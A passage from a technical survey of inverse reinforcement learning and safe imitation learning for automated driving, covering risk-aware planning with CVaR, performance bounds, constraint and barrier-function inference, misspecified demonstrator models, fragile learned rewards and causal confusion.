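A planner that uses the posterior mean will hold speed because yielding earns 0.2 less on average. But yielding also removes a one-in-five chance of doing a full unit worse, and a cautious engineer needs a planner that can accept a lower average reward to avoid such a risk in longer tasks.

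### Planning for the worst share of rewards

The last column of the table is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, built a planner around it, which they call BROIL. Let X be the value of a policy when the reward is drawn from the posterior, and let 1 − α be the share of worst cases that matters, so that α = 0.8 means the worst 20%. Then

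CVaR(X) = max over σ of [ σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) ]

where (σ − X)₊ is the shortfall below σ, or zero if there is none. The best σ is the cut-off between the worst cases and the rest. This form is useful because posterior samples come in lumps, and the cut-off can fall inside one. For the worst 30% in the merging example, Hold earns 0 in two thirds of the cases and 1.5 in the other third, an average of 0.5. Setting σ = 1.5 gives the same answer: 1.5 − (0.2 × 1.5)/0.3 = 0.5.

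To plan over many steps, BROIL searches over occupancy measures, the discounted visit counts that GAIL also uses. A policy's value under any one reward is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a), which is linear in ρ. The visits must also be physically possible, which gives one linear equation per state:

Σ ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ T(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, the left-hand sum runs over actions, and the right-hand sum runs over all the state-action pairs that could lead to s. The planner then works as follows:

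1. Draw a few thousand rewards from the posterior.
2. Find the ρ and σ that maximise λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × CVaR.
3. Divide each ρ(s, a) by the total for its state to obtain the probability of each action.

Step 2 is a linear programme, and a laptop can solve it for thousands of states in a few minutes. The engineer chooses λ. In the merging example, Hold scores 1.2λ and Yield scores 1, so the car holds only if λ is above 0.83. Brown and colleagues advise against ignoring the average, since a car that did might never merge onto a busy motorway.

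In one test, the task was to decide when to replace machine parts in a factory, where the cost of leaving old parts in place was uncertain. The planner used 2,000 sampled rewards and considered the worst 1%. With λ = 1 it never replaced anything. With λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and replaced them at random in the middle-aged ones. Randomising evens out the average results under different rewards, but each machine still either gets a new part or does not. A car that yielded at random would be hedging in the same way, and other drivers would find it hard to predict.

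The other test used a grid of white and red cells and one demonstration, which kept to the white cells but did not cover part of the grid. The plan for the mean reward took a short cut through red cells. Surprisingly, the plan with the best CVaR also took a short cut, through one red cell, because it was quick and white cells might be penalised too. The planner avoided red completely only when Brown and colleagues measured value relative to the demonstrator's, because entering red then scores badly under any reward that penalises it. An engineer who wants a robust policy therefore still has to choose what to measure its value against. BROIL beat maximum entropy IRL and an older worst-case method on both average value and CVaR, but the scores came from the same kind of posterior that BROIL optimises and were not checked against a true reward.

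BROIL also protects only against uncertainty about the reward. In the earlier example of a gap that closes half the time, if the engineer is sure of the rewards, going has an expected value of 0 and therefore a CVaR of 0, even though half the attempts end badly.

### What the change of planner is worth

Linear programming needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements by adjusting a policy step by step in a simulator. In each round, the method runs the policy, scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward, finds σ, and improves the policy with extra weight on the rewards under which it does worst. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, those rewards get 21 times the weight of other, equally probable rewards.

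They tested the method on two simulated robots, using ranked pairs of trajectories from people or programs. A mobile robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border and had only three ranked pairs to learn from. A robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps at target | Steps in unfamiliar region |
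|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Best policy for the posterior mean | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Blend of average and CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The methods in the last two rows infer the posterior in the same way, so the difference in their results comes from the planning rule. The result on the rubbish task is for the best λ that Javed and colleagues tried, and an engineer who didn't know the true reward could not choose λ this way. Setting λ near zero sometimes made training unstable. In a navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2, both on average and on CVaR, which λ = 0 was meant to maximise.

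The unfamiliar region shows why the posterior mean is a poor guide to features missing from the data. The region's weight could be anywhere from −1 to +1 under the posterior, and the mean happened to be slightly positive, so the arm maximising expected reward entered the region.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that an engineer writes by hand has the same gap. Someone who designs a reward on a test track without cyclists may give cyclists no weight, simply because the question never came up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which is to treat the written reward r̃ as an observation about the true reward r:

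P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β × value under r of the policy that r̃ produces in the design setting)

A designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the setting they had in mind. On the test track, each policy has the same value under a true reward that penalises closeness to cyclists as under one that ignores it, so the designer's choice of zero for that weight leaves the posterior on the true weight the same as the prior.

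That alone does not make the car careful. Suppose passing one unit closer to a cyclist gains 0.3 units of progress, and the weight on closeness is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1. The average weight is zero, so a planner that maximises the average reward passes closer, just as it would if it took the written reward literally. A planner that maximises the average over the worst third of cases keeps away, because passing closer would score −0.7 there.

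The planner will also avoid fresh road paint if paint is new to it and the prior is equally uncertain about how paint affects the reward. Brown and colleagues criticise planning for the worst possible reward for this reason, because a robot may refuse to cross red flooring in case it is lava. A prior that encodes which unfamiliar things are likely to matter would help. Inverse reward design also needs a feature for the unfamiliar thing, because a planner cannot be uncertain about the weight of a feature it lacks.

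### Bounds on how much a policy could lose

An engineer may already have a policy and want to know how bad it could be. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a bound from the posterior:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior, scaled so that the absolute weights sum to 1. Without this step, doubling a reward would double the loss.
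2. For each reward, compute the policy's loss, V* − Vπ.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss in position k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

The bound is on the value at risk, the loss that the policy stays within with probability α. Of N sampled losses, the number below this value varies by chance, with mean Nα and variance Nα(1 − α), so the formula selects a loss further up the sorted list to allow for an unlucky sample. With 1,000 rewards, α = 0.95 and 95% confidence (z = 1.645), it selects the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

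In the merging example with unscaled rewards, Hold loses 0 if w = 0.5 and 1 if w = 2, while Yield loses 0.5 if w = 0.5 and 0 if w = 2. At α = 0.95, the value at risk is 1 for Hold and 0.5 for Yield. At α = 0.8, the value at risk for Hold drops to 0 because Hold loses nothing in exactly 80% of cases. It would still be 0 if the loss in the other 20% were 1,000. Brown and colleagues use CVaR partly because value at risk can ignore such large losses, and partly because finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally intractable in general.

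Brown and Niekum compared their sampled bound with one derived from feature matching, which uses the largest gap between the policy's and the demonstrator's feature expectations. The feature-matching bound assumes an optimal demonstrator and an adversarial reward, however implausible that reward is. On grid navigation and a simulated driving task, the sampled bound was tighter and more accurate. It also needed several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier theoretical guarantees. The ActiveVaR rule in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on the sampled bound.

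### Knowing when to stop asking

A bound of this kind can tell a robot when it has seen enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the demonstrations D sufficient when

P( regret ≤ ε | D ) ≥ α

The PAC condition that Bajgar and colleagues use in active learning has the same form, with α = 1 − δ. Trinh and colleagues express regret as a fraction, so that a user can ask for "within 10%" without knowing the units of the reward:

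normalised regret = (V* − Vπ) / (V* − value of acting at random)

A normalised regret of 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. The fraction is easier to read but can reverse a safety judgement. If w = 2, random choice earns −0.67 on average, so Hold has a normalised regret of 1/1.67 = 0.6. If w = 0.5, random choice earns 1.33, close to the best possible 1.5, so Yield has a normalised regret of 0.5/0.17 = 3. By this measure Yield is riskier than Hold, although the most it can lose is half as much. Trinh and colleagues also offer a criterion based on the percentage improvement over a baseline policy, which suits an engineer who already has a safe but slow policy.

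On five-by-five grids with four features, the bounds on regret fell close to zero within five or six demonstrations, and they were correctly above the true regret in almost every grid. Simpler stopping rules require that the policy has stopped changing or that it predicts some held-out demonstrations. Repetitive demonstrations can satisfy either rule. For example, a hundred recordings from an empty road would leave the merging policy unchanged without revealing anything about w.

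### Limits instead of penalties

All these methods trade safety against other rewards at some rate. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and taking a gap gains 2 units of progress with a one-in-1,000 chance of a collision. The expected penalty is 1 unit, so the car goes. Raising the collision penalty to 10,000 makes the expected penalty 10 units, so the car waits, but it would still go on a trip where the same gap gained 11 units. A limit that forbids any manoeuvre with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of collision rules out taking the gap in every case, however much progress it would gain.

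The usual formal version is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward subject to

expected total cost ≤ d

With d above zero, this limits violations but does not prohibit them. A hard limit, however, gives no guidance when no action can satisfy it. If another car cuts in and no action can restore the minimum distance at once, a penalty still ranks the bad options, whereas a hard limit does not.

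Limits can be as hard to write down as rewards, so researchers infer them too. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Scobee and Sastry assume that the reward is known and that the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model, but never takes a forbidden trajectory:

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if the constraints C allow τ, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) sums exp(R) over the allowed trajectories only. The best explanation makes Z(C) small without forbidding anything in the demonstrations. Checking every combination of constraints would take too long, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the single constraint that removes the most probability from trajectories nobody demonstrated. It stops when another constraint would add little.

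Suppose the engineer believes that merging drivers care only about progress (w = 0), and ten new encounters contain six yields, four holds and no pushes. Under that reward, drivers would push 67% of the time. Adding a constraint that forbids Push triples the probability of each recorded choice, which makes the ten encounters over 50,000 times as likely. But drivers with w = 1.34 and no constraint would also produce ten encounters without a push nearly half the time, so the inferred constraint is only as reliable as the assumed reward. A single push in the data, like the one in the original ten encounters, would have ruled the constraint out.

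### Learning to stay safe from safe demonstrations

Later methods replace the list of constraints with a network that estimates how likely each step is to be safe, and multiply the estimates along a trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object that one doubtful step can then make a whole trajectory look unsafe. Even if each of 200 steps is rated 99% safe, the trajectory is rated only 13% safe. A large reward can also lead the agent to take steps whose safety is uncertain.

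The SafeQIL algorithm evaluates states one at a time. A discriminator estimates whether a state resembles the demonstrations. If it does, the agent receives the known task reward, and if not, it receives a penalty that grows as the resemblance shrinks. Another term discourages Q-values in unfamiliar states from exceeding an estimate taken from a matched demonstration. The agent can therefore still learn to recover after straying from the demonstrations.

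Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. The table shows each method's safety cost, with the task reward in brackets.

| Task | Human | No constraints | VICRL, which infers constraints | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals past hazards | 0 (11.4) | 49.2 (27.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) |
| Circle inside a boundary | 0 (24.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) |
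| Press buttons | 0 (14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) |
| Push an object | 0 (7.5) | 245.4 (1.5) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 93% compared with unconstrained learning, and it kept more of the reward than VICRL in three of four tasks. Learning from forty safe examples made the agent safer but considerably reduced its performance. The agent was still far from safe, whereas the human demonstrators had no violations.

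A conventional planner can also enforce an inferred constraint alongside hand-written limits. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a cost for each change of state from recorded traffic and requires it to stay below 0.05, while the planner separately enforces limits such as a ten-metre gap to the car in front. In the reported results, no planned step broke the learned constraint. Because the planner enforces that same constraint, this result shows that the optimiser works but is weak evidence that the constraint matches what drivers consider acceptable. The published training formula also treats the normalising constant as fixed, so a cost of zero everywhere, which forbids nothing, would satisfy the formula as written.

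### Barrier functions

Control engineers have a stricter tool. A barrier function h gives a positive number to safe states and a negative number to unsafe ones, and the controller must choose actions for which

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s), with κ between 0 and 1

If h is the distance to the car in front minus ten metres, and κ = 0.1, a car with 20 metres to spare may lose two metres in the next step, while a car with one metre to spare may lose only ten centimetres. A car that starts safe therefore stays safe, and one that starts too close has to open the gap. The proof requires that h is correct, that the model of the next state is accurate, and that some available action always satisfies the condition. The last requirement may fail if the brakes are too weak.

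In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn h from demonstrations. They keep the adversarial training of GAIL but restrict the discriminator to the form h(s′) − h(s) + κh(s), treating the demonstrator's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. They trained a small robot car in simulation with randomly placed obstacles, then ran each version 20 times on real obstacle courses. MPAIL is an adversarial method that plans ahead instead of learning a fixed policy.

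| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The improvement is large, and it held for obstacle layouts not seen in training. But the evidence is experimental and falls short of the control engineer's guarantee, because nothing proves that the learned h meets the barrier condition in every state. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 14%. The labels are also crude, because if the learner finds a safe route the demonstrator never used, the method marks the states along it as unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the method too conservative.

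### Costs inferred from scenario tests

Developers of automated cars already write down a good deal of what they want, in the form of pass-or-fail tests. Fischer, Werling and colleagues, in *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, use these tests as the data in place of demonstrations. Each test measures some feature f of the planned trajectory and passes if f ≥ 0. For example, f might be the final gap to the car in front minus the required gap. The likelihood of the planner's parameters θ is

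P(tests | θ) = Π 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

where the product runs over the tests. Passing by a huge margin adds almost nothing, which makes it harder for one generous pass to make up for a failure elsewhere. The algorithm proposes new parameters at random, reruns the planner in every scenario, and gives more weight to whichever tests are still failing.

In simulated car-following, the share of tests passed in 20 new scenarios rose from 55% to 100%. The same kind of planner had generated the trajectories used for the tests, so a perfect set of parameters was known to exist. On recorded traffic, where each human driver has a different style, the team used six tests from three scenarios, and the planner then passed 24 of 30 tests in new scenarios. The other cars replayed their recorded motion and could not react.

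This approach needs no theory of how people choose. It can also set a stricter standard than people meet, such as a longer following distance than the recorded drivers kept. The guarantee then depends on whether the tests cover the situations that matter, because passing them does not show how the system behaves in untested scenarios.

### Demonstrators who are cautious themselves

The demonstrations can also make the inferred reward more cautious. Suppose a gap in traffic stays open 80% of the time, for a reward of 3, and otherwise closes, for a reward of −3. Going has an average reward of 1.8 and waiting has a reward of 1, but a driver who judges by the worst 20% of outcomes will wait. An observer who assumes that drivers maximise the average reward would have to infer a reward of −7 or less for going when the gap closes. A car that uses this inferred reward and also plans with CVaR counts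 the driver's caution twice.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for such demonstrators by treating the reward itself as random. A Bayesian posterior describes an observer's uncertainty about a fixed reward, whereas their method estimates how much the reward varies from one occasion to the next. It looks for reward distributions under which the demonstrator's total does at least as well as the learner's at every quantile, from the worst outcomes to the best, and penalises

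∫ (learner's quantile − demonstrator's quantile)₊ dv, with v running from 0 to 1

The policy then maximises a risk measure chosen in advance, usually the average of the worst 5%.

On a small grid with one reliable goal and one variable goal, a risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine out of ten demonstrations. The method recovered both the average rewards and their variability, which Bayesian IRL missed. On a simulated running robot that risked a large random penalty above a certain speed, the method scored 3,469 after ten demonstrations, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for behaviour cloning. Wu and colleagues also compared rewards inferred from mouse behaviour to measured dopamine levels, a rare check against a physical signal, and found a correlation of about 0.3 between the averages.

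The demonstrators on the running robot had been trained with CVaR, the same type of risk measure that the method assumes. The method performs worse if the attitude to risk it assumes is too far from the demonstrator's. A driver who avoids a gap may be averse to variation in the outcome or may dislike gaps, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone identifies the true reward.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

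The most serious objection to the bounds on policy loss is that they depend, through the posterior, on a model of how people choose. In the earlier comparison of w = 1 with w = 2, after 100 encounters w = 1 was almost certain under the plain Boltzmann model, while w = 2 was more probable under the model with 5% random choices. Holding speed loses nothing if w = 1, so the 99% bound on its loss is zero under the plain model, but the correct bound is 1 if the other model is right.

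Brown and Niekum defend the Boltzmann formula by citing studies in which it predicted human actions well. Those studies support using it for typical behaviour, but a bound depends on the rare choices that fit the formula worst, such as the single push. Trinh and colleagues offer more direct evidence from a user study in which imperfect demonstrations were enough for their robots to reach the performance users had asked for. This result is reassuring for the tasks they tried, but it is not a guarantee.

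It is better to include several models of the demonstrator in the posterior, which works as long as one of them is roughly right. If the plain model and the one with random choices start out equally likely, the probability of w = 2 after 100 encounters is 43%, and the 99% bound on Hold's loss is correctly 1. Assuming a less reliable demonstrator is not always cautious, because a lower β makes w = 2 more probable, which is dangerous for a car that relies on other drivers to yield.

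Engineers can also check the model against the data. At w = 1, the plain model predicts 42 yields in 100 encounters, but drivers yielded 60 times. A discrepancy that large is reason enough not to quote the bound. On the road, a planner can widen its predictions when people act unexpectedly. Neither check would detect a reward that fits perfectly on dry roads but fails on ice.

The remaining option is to constrain the planner with a limit that does not depend on any inferred reward, such as a rule-based filter that enforces a minimum following distance. Such a rule replaces assumptions about what drivers want with assumptions about reaction times and how hard cars can brake, which engineers can measure on a test track. But human drivers often follow more closely than these rules require, so they may repeatedly move into the space left by a car that obeys one.

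## Simulated tests in which the true reward is known

A bound on how much a policy could lose is only as reliable as the inferred reward, and experimenters can compare that reward with the true one only in a simulation. The demonstrator is usually a program that follows the assumed model of choice, so a good score shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would learn from people. Some experimenters therefore break an assumption on purpose, by simulating a biased demonstrator or changing the environment after inferring the reward.

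### Measuring the error in an inferred reward

Many tests train a policy on the inferred reward and score only its return, the total it earns under the true reward. This is a weak test, because a wrong reward can pass it. In the merging example, fitting both weights to the ten encounters gave −0.29 on progress and −0.41 on closeness. If the true weights are 1 and −1.34, yielding at the merge earns the most under both rewards, so a car trained on the wrong one would still earn the highest possible return.

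Comparing the weights directly exposes the error. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two lists of weights and ignores their overall scale. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here it is

(1 × −0.29 + −1.34 × −0.41) / (1.67 × 0.50) ≈ 0.31

where 1.67 and 0.50 are the lengths of the two lists.

Cosine similarity changes if the engineer measures closeness in different units. Skalse and Abate's distance avoids this by comparing how two rewards rank policies. But the ranking, and therefore the distance, depends on the environment. At the merge, the two rewards are only 0.12 apart. On an empty road, the distance reaches its maximum of 1 because they rank the options in opposite orders.

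When a method returns a posterior, the experimenter can also check how much probability the posterior gives to the true reward. The experimenter can check calibration too, since 90% intervals should contain the truth 90% of the time.

### Posteriors on 100 random grids

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues applied these checks to QVIRL in August 2026, on 100 random 8×8 grids. They drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each, which left at least 39 of the 64 states unvisited. The algorithms received the correct β and a prior identical to the distribution of the true rewards. ValueWalk, which samples from the true posterior, was the reference.

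| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted choices | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

QVIRL's approximations seem to do little harm to its calibration. AVRIL is badly overconfident, with nearly half of the true rewards falling outside its 90% intervals, even though the researchers tuned its parameter λ against ValueWalk's results on ten other grids. An engineer with a large problem could not tune λ this way. On a separate three-by-three grid, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the spread of AVRIL's posterior to almost nothing in eight of the nine states.

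Good calibration is easy to achieve in this experiment. The true rewards were drawn from the prior, so the prior's own 90% intervals would also have contained them about 90% of the time, without any demonstrations. The log density is more informative. It averages −½ log(2πe × 3²) ≈ −2.52 for the prior alone, and even exact inference from 25 recorded actions improved it only to −2.43, because the demonstrations reveal little about the reward of most states. AVRIL's log density was −7.57, much worse than the prior's.

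The last row of the table shows again that a method can predict behaviour well without inferring the reward accurately. AVRIL's predictions of the demonstrator's choices were almost as close to the reference as QVIRL's, although its rewards were much further away than QVIRL's.

### Acting on the posterior

The researchers then planned with each posterior, once for its average reward and once for the worst 10% of rewards. The next table gives the resulting policies' scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible under the true reward. The last two columns use rewards sampled from ValueWalk's posterior instead of the true reward, so a score there can exceed 100.

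| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, planning for the average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, planning for the worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, planning for the average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, planning for the worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, planning for the average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, planning for the worst 10% | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
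| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

When planning targeted the average, QVIRL came close to the reference, while AVRIL did worse than random behaviour. Planning for the worst cases barely improved QVIRL's tail score, from 49.0 to 49.7, a change well within the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8, and it lowered the posterior average by nearly 17 points. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than its centre. Planners such as BROIL rely on those tails.

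A tail score measures how cautious a policy is given the evidence. The policy in the bottom row is the best under the true reward, but it has a poor tail score because it passes through states that no demonstration covered, and the posterior still gives some probability to their being bad.

Accounting for uncertainty can still improve a plan. In a smaller example, the only unknown was the reward of one cell on a short cut. Under the posterior mean, the short cut was worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the planner took the short cut. Subtracting two standard deviations lowered the short cut's value to 2.7, so the planner took the detour.

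The same study included Highway, a simulator in which a car changes lane and speed among other vehicles for up to 30 seconds. The car observes its own position and velocity and those of the four nearest vehicles. It earns reward for speed and for keeping right, and loses reward for crashing. QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less from run to run. But with three demonstrations every method reached that level, including behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, so success on this task is weak evidence that an inferred reward is correct. The score also combines speed, lane and crashes, so it does not measure safety separately.

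### Demonstrators with a known bias

In these experiments, the demonstrator's errors matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated demonstrators with other faults, including optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They created each fault by changing one part of the equation that defines an optimal agent's values, and they could adjust the fault's strength.

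A demonstrator's bias often helped the algorithm infer the reward, provided the algorithm knew the bias. On 20 small random MDPs, every type of bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the algorithm learned more than it did from a perfectly rational demonstrator. Bias can help because it can separate rewards under which a rational agent may act identically. In a simulated merge with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two cars. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared strongly about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

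| Steps planned ahead | Information gained, out of 2 bits | Cosine similarity to the true reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | almost 0 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The bottom row is a driving version of the merging calculation. The far-sighted driver's behaviour revealed almost nothing about the reward, and the inferred weights were badly wrong, yet a car that optimised them still earned a return of 0.856. The three-step driver led to the most accurate weights, but the five-step driver led to the highest return.

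Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, so that robots learn more from them. People would have to give such driving demonstrations in a simulator, because the informative behaviour here was driving off the road.

When the bias was unknown and the algorithm treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, the resulting posterior could be worse than the prior, so it would have been better to skip the inference. A rough model of the bias often removed much of the error. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness, still tended to give better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

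More data can make this sort of error worse. Cundy and Filan simulated their taxi driver, who plans in familiar routines, and applied standard Bayesian IRL to a growing number of trips. The probability it assigned to the true reward fell steadily. After five trips it was below 0.03, compared with 0.55 for a method that allowed for routines without specifying in advance which ones the driver used.

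### Selfish and considerate drivers in one data set

Recordings of traffic mix people with different priorities, and a method that fits one reward to all of them has to compromise somehow. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lets the engineer choose the compromise. The method scores each recorded step for the driver's own progress and for the effect on others. Slowing down to let others through a junction counts in the driver's favour, and forcing them to brake counts against. An angle α combines the two scores:

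target = cos α × own score + sin α × social score

At 0° only the driver's own progress matters, and at 90° only the effect on others. Training adds a penalty to IQ-Learn's objective:

(inferred reward − λ × target)²

The idea is that IQ-Learn picks up driving skill from everyone while the penalty selects the attitude.

Koev trained three demonstrators at a simulated junction, with α set to 0°, 45° and 90° respectively, and mixed their recordings in equal parts. Each trip ended on collision, on arrival or when time ran out.

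| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator, 0° | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Demonstrator, 45° | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Demonstrator, 90° | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Plain IQ-Learn | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| With penalty, 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| With penalty, 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| With penalty, 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The angle clearly affects behaviour, and at 90° the car hardly ever crossed. Collisions fell from 29% to 23% mostly because the car crossed less often, although Koev reads the fall as a benefit of moderate consideration for others. Among trips that did not run out of time, 35% ended in a collision at 0° and 33% at 45°.

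Simulated drivers that crash on a quarter of their trips are also poor stand-ins for human drivers. The engineer has to write both scores by hand, which brings back part of the problem that IRL was meant to remove. In the experiments, the target used each score's discounted total over the rest of the trip instead of its immediate value. The recovered reward therefore depends partly on what happened next in that particular traffic, so its use at another junction is doubtful.

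### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A stricter test is to freeze the inferred reward and use it to train a new policy that had no part in the inference. Fu and colleagues used AIRL to infer a reward in one simulated environment, then trained a new policy on it in another, where the same actions had different results. AIRL's state-only rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that did not account for shaping failed. Without the change of environment, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, so a test of imitation alone would have missed the difference. The simulated environments met the proof's condition on how states connect, but real traffic may not.

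A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from a program that compared pairs of short trajectories using the true reward. As in guided cost learning, a policy trained alongside the reward and supplied new trajectories for learning it. The researchers then froze the reward, trained new policies on it and scored them under the true reward.

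On a simulated running robot, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. More training improved the original policy but worsened new policies trained from scratch on the learned reward. The researchers suspect that a well-trained policy produces mostly examples of good running, so the reward network gets few examples of the clumsy movement that every new policy starts with. Recordings of careful drivers similarly contain few near-collisions.

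The mechanism was easier to see in a simpler world with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely left that room, so the network's reward values outside it were close to arbitrary, and some were higher than any inside. Several fresh policies pursued these false rewards and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks trained on different samples of the data, the false rewards shrank, and every fresh policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem.

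These results come from comparisons and simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues do not assume that averaging would work on larger tasks. The results are consistent with those from guided cost learning, whose finished cost function worked poorly for training a new almond-pouring controller. Newer methods sometimes pass this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward and corrects it using feedback. Fresh policies trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance declined when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. Developers extend training in the same way when they keep improving a planner against a fixed reward.

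### Causal confusion

Extra information can also make a learner worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Suppose a network learns to drive by copying a person, and its camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking better than any pedestrian does, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network never starts to brake. A network trained without the dashboard in view learns to brake for pedestrians instead and drives well.

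De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several control tasks and games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this improved the network's predictions on recordings it had not seen but lowered its score when it played. They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one version of a cloned driver also received the car's recent path as input.

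| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but all three driving measures favour the version that predicted worse. An open-loop test, which only compares a planner's output with recordings, would have led to the wrong choice. As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training a network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by trying policies out or by asking the demonstrator about states where the candidate policies disagree.

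These experiments concern cloned policies, but causal confusion can also affect inferred rewards. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Tien and colleagues found it in rewards learned from comparisons on three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. A reward network given the dashboard as input might assign reward to a lit brake light itself, and a planner could then collect reward by braking unnecessarily.

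The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several versions of it, including one in which a car learns to stay stopped when its speed reading is zero. So far, each version has needed either its own fix or repeated questions to a human expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another.

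## Experiments with people

Experimenters can look up a simulated demonstrator's true reward, but not a person's. They can still ask people which behaviour they prefer and observe how people respond to a machine that acts on an inferred reward.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

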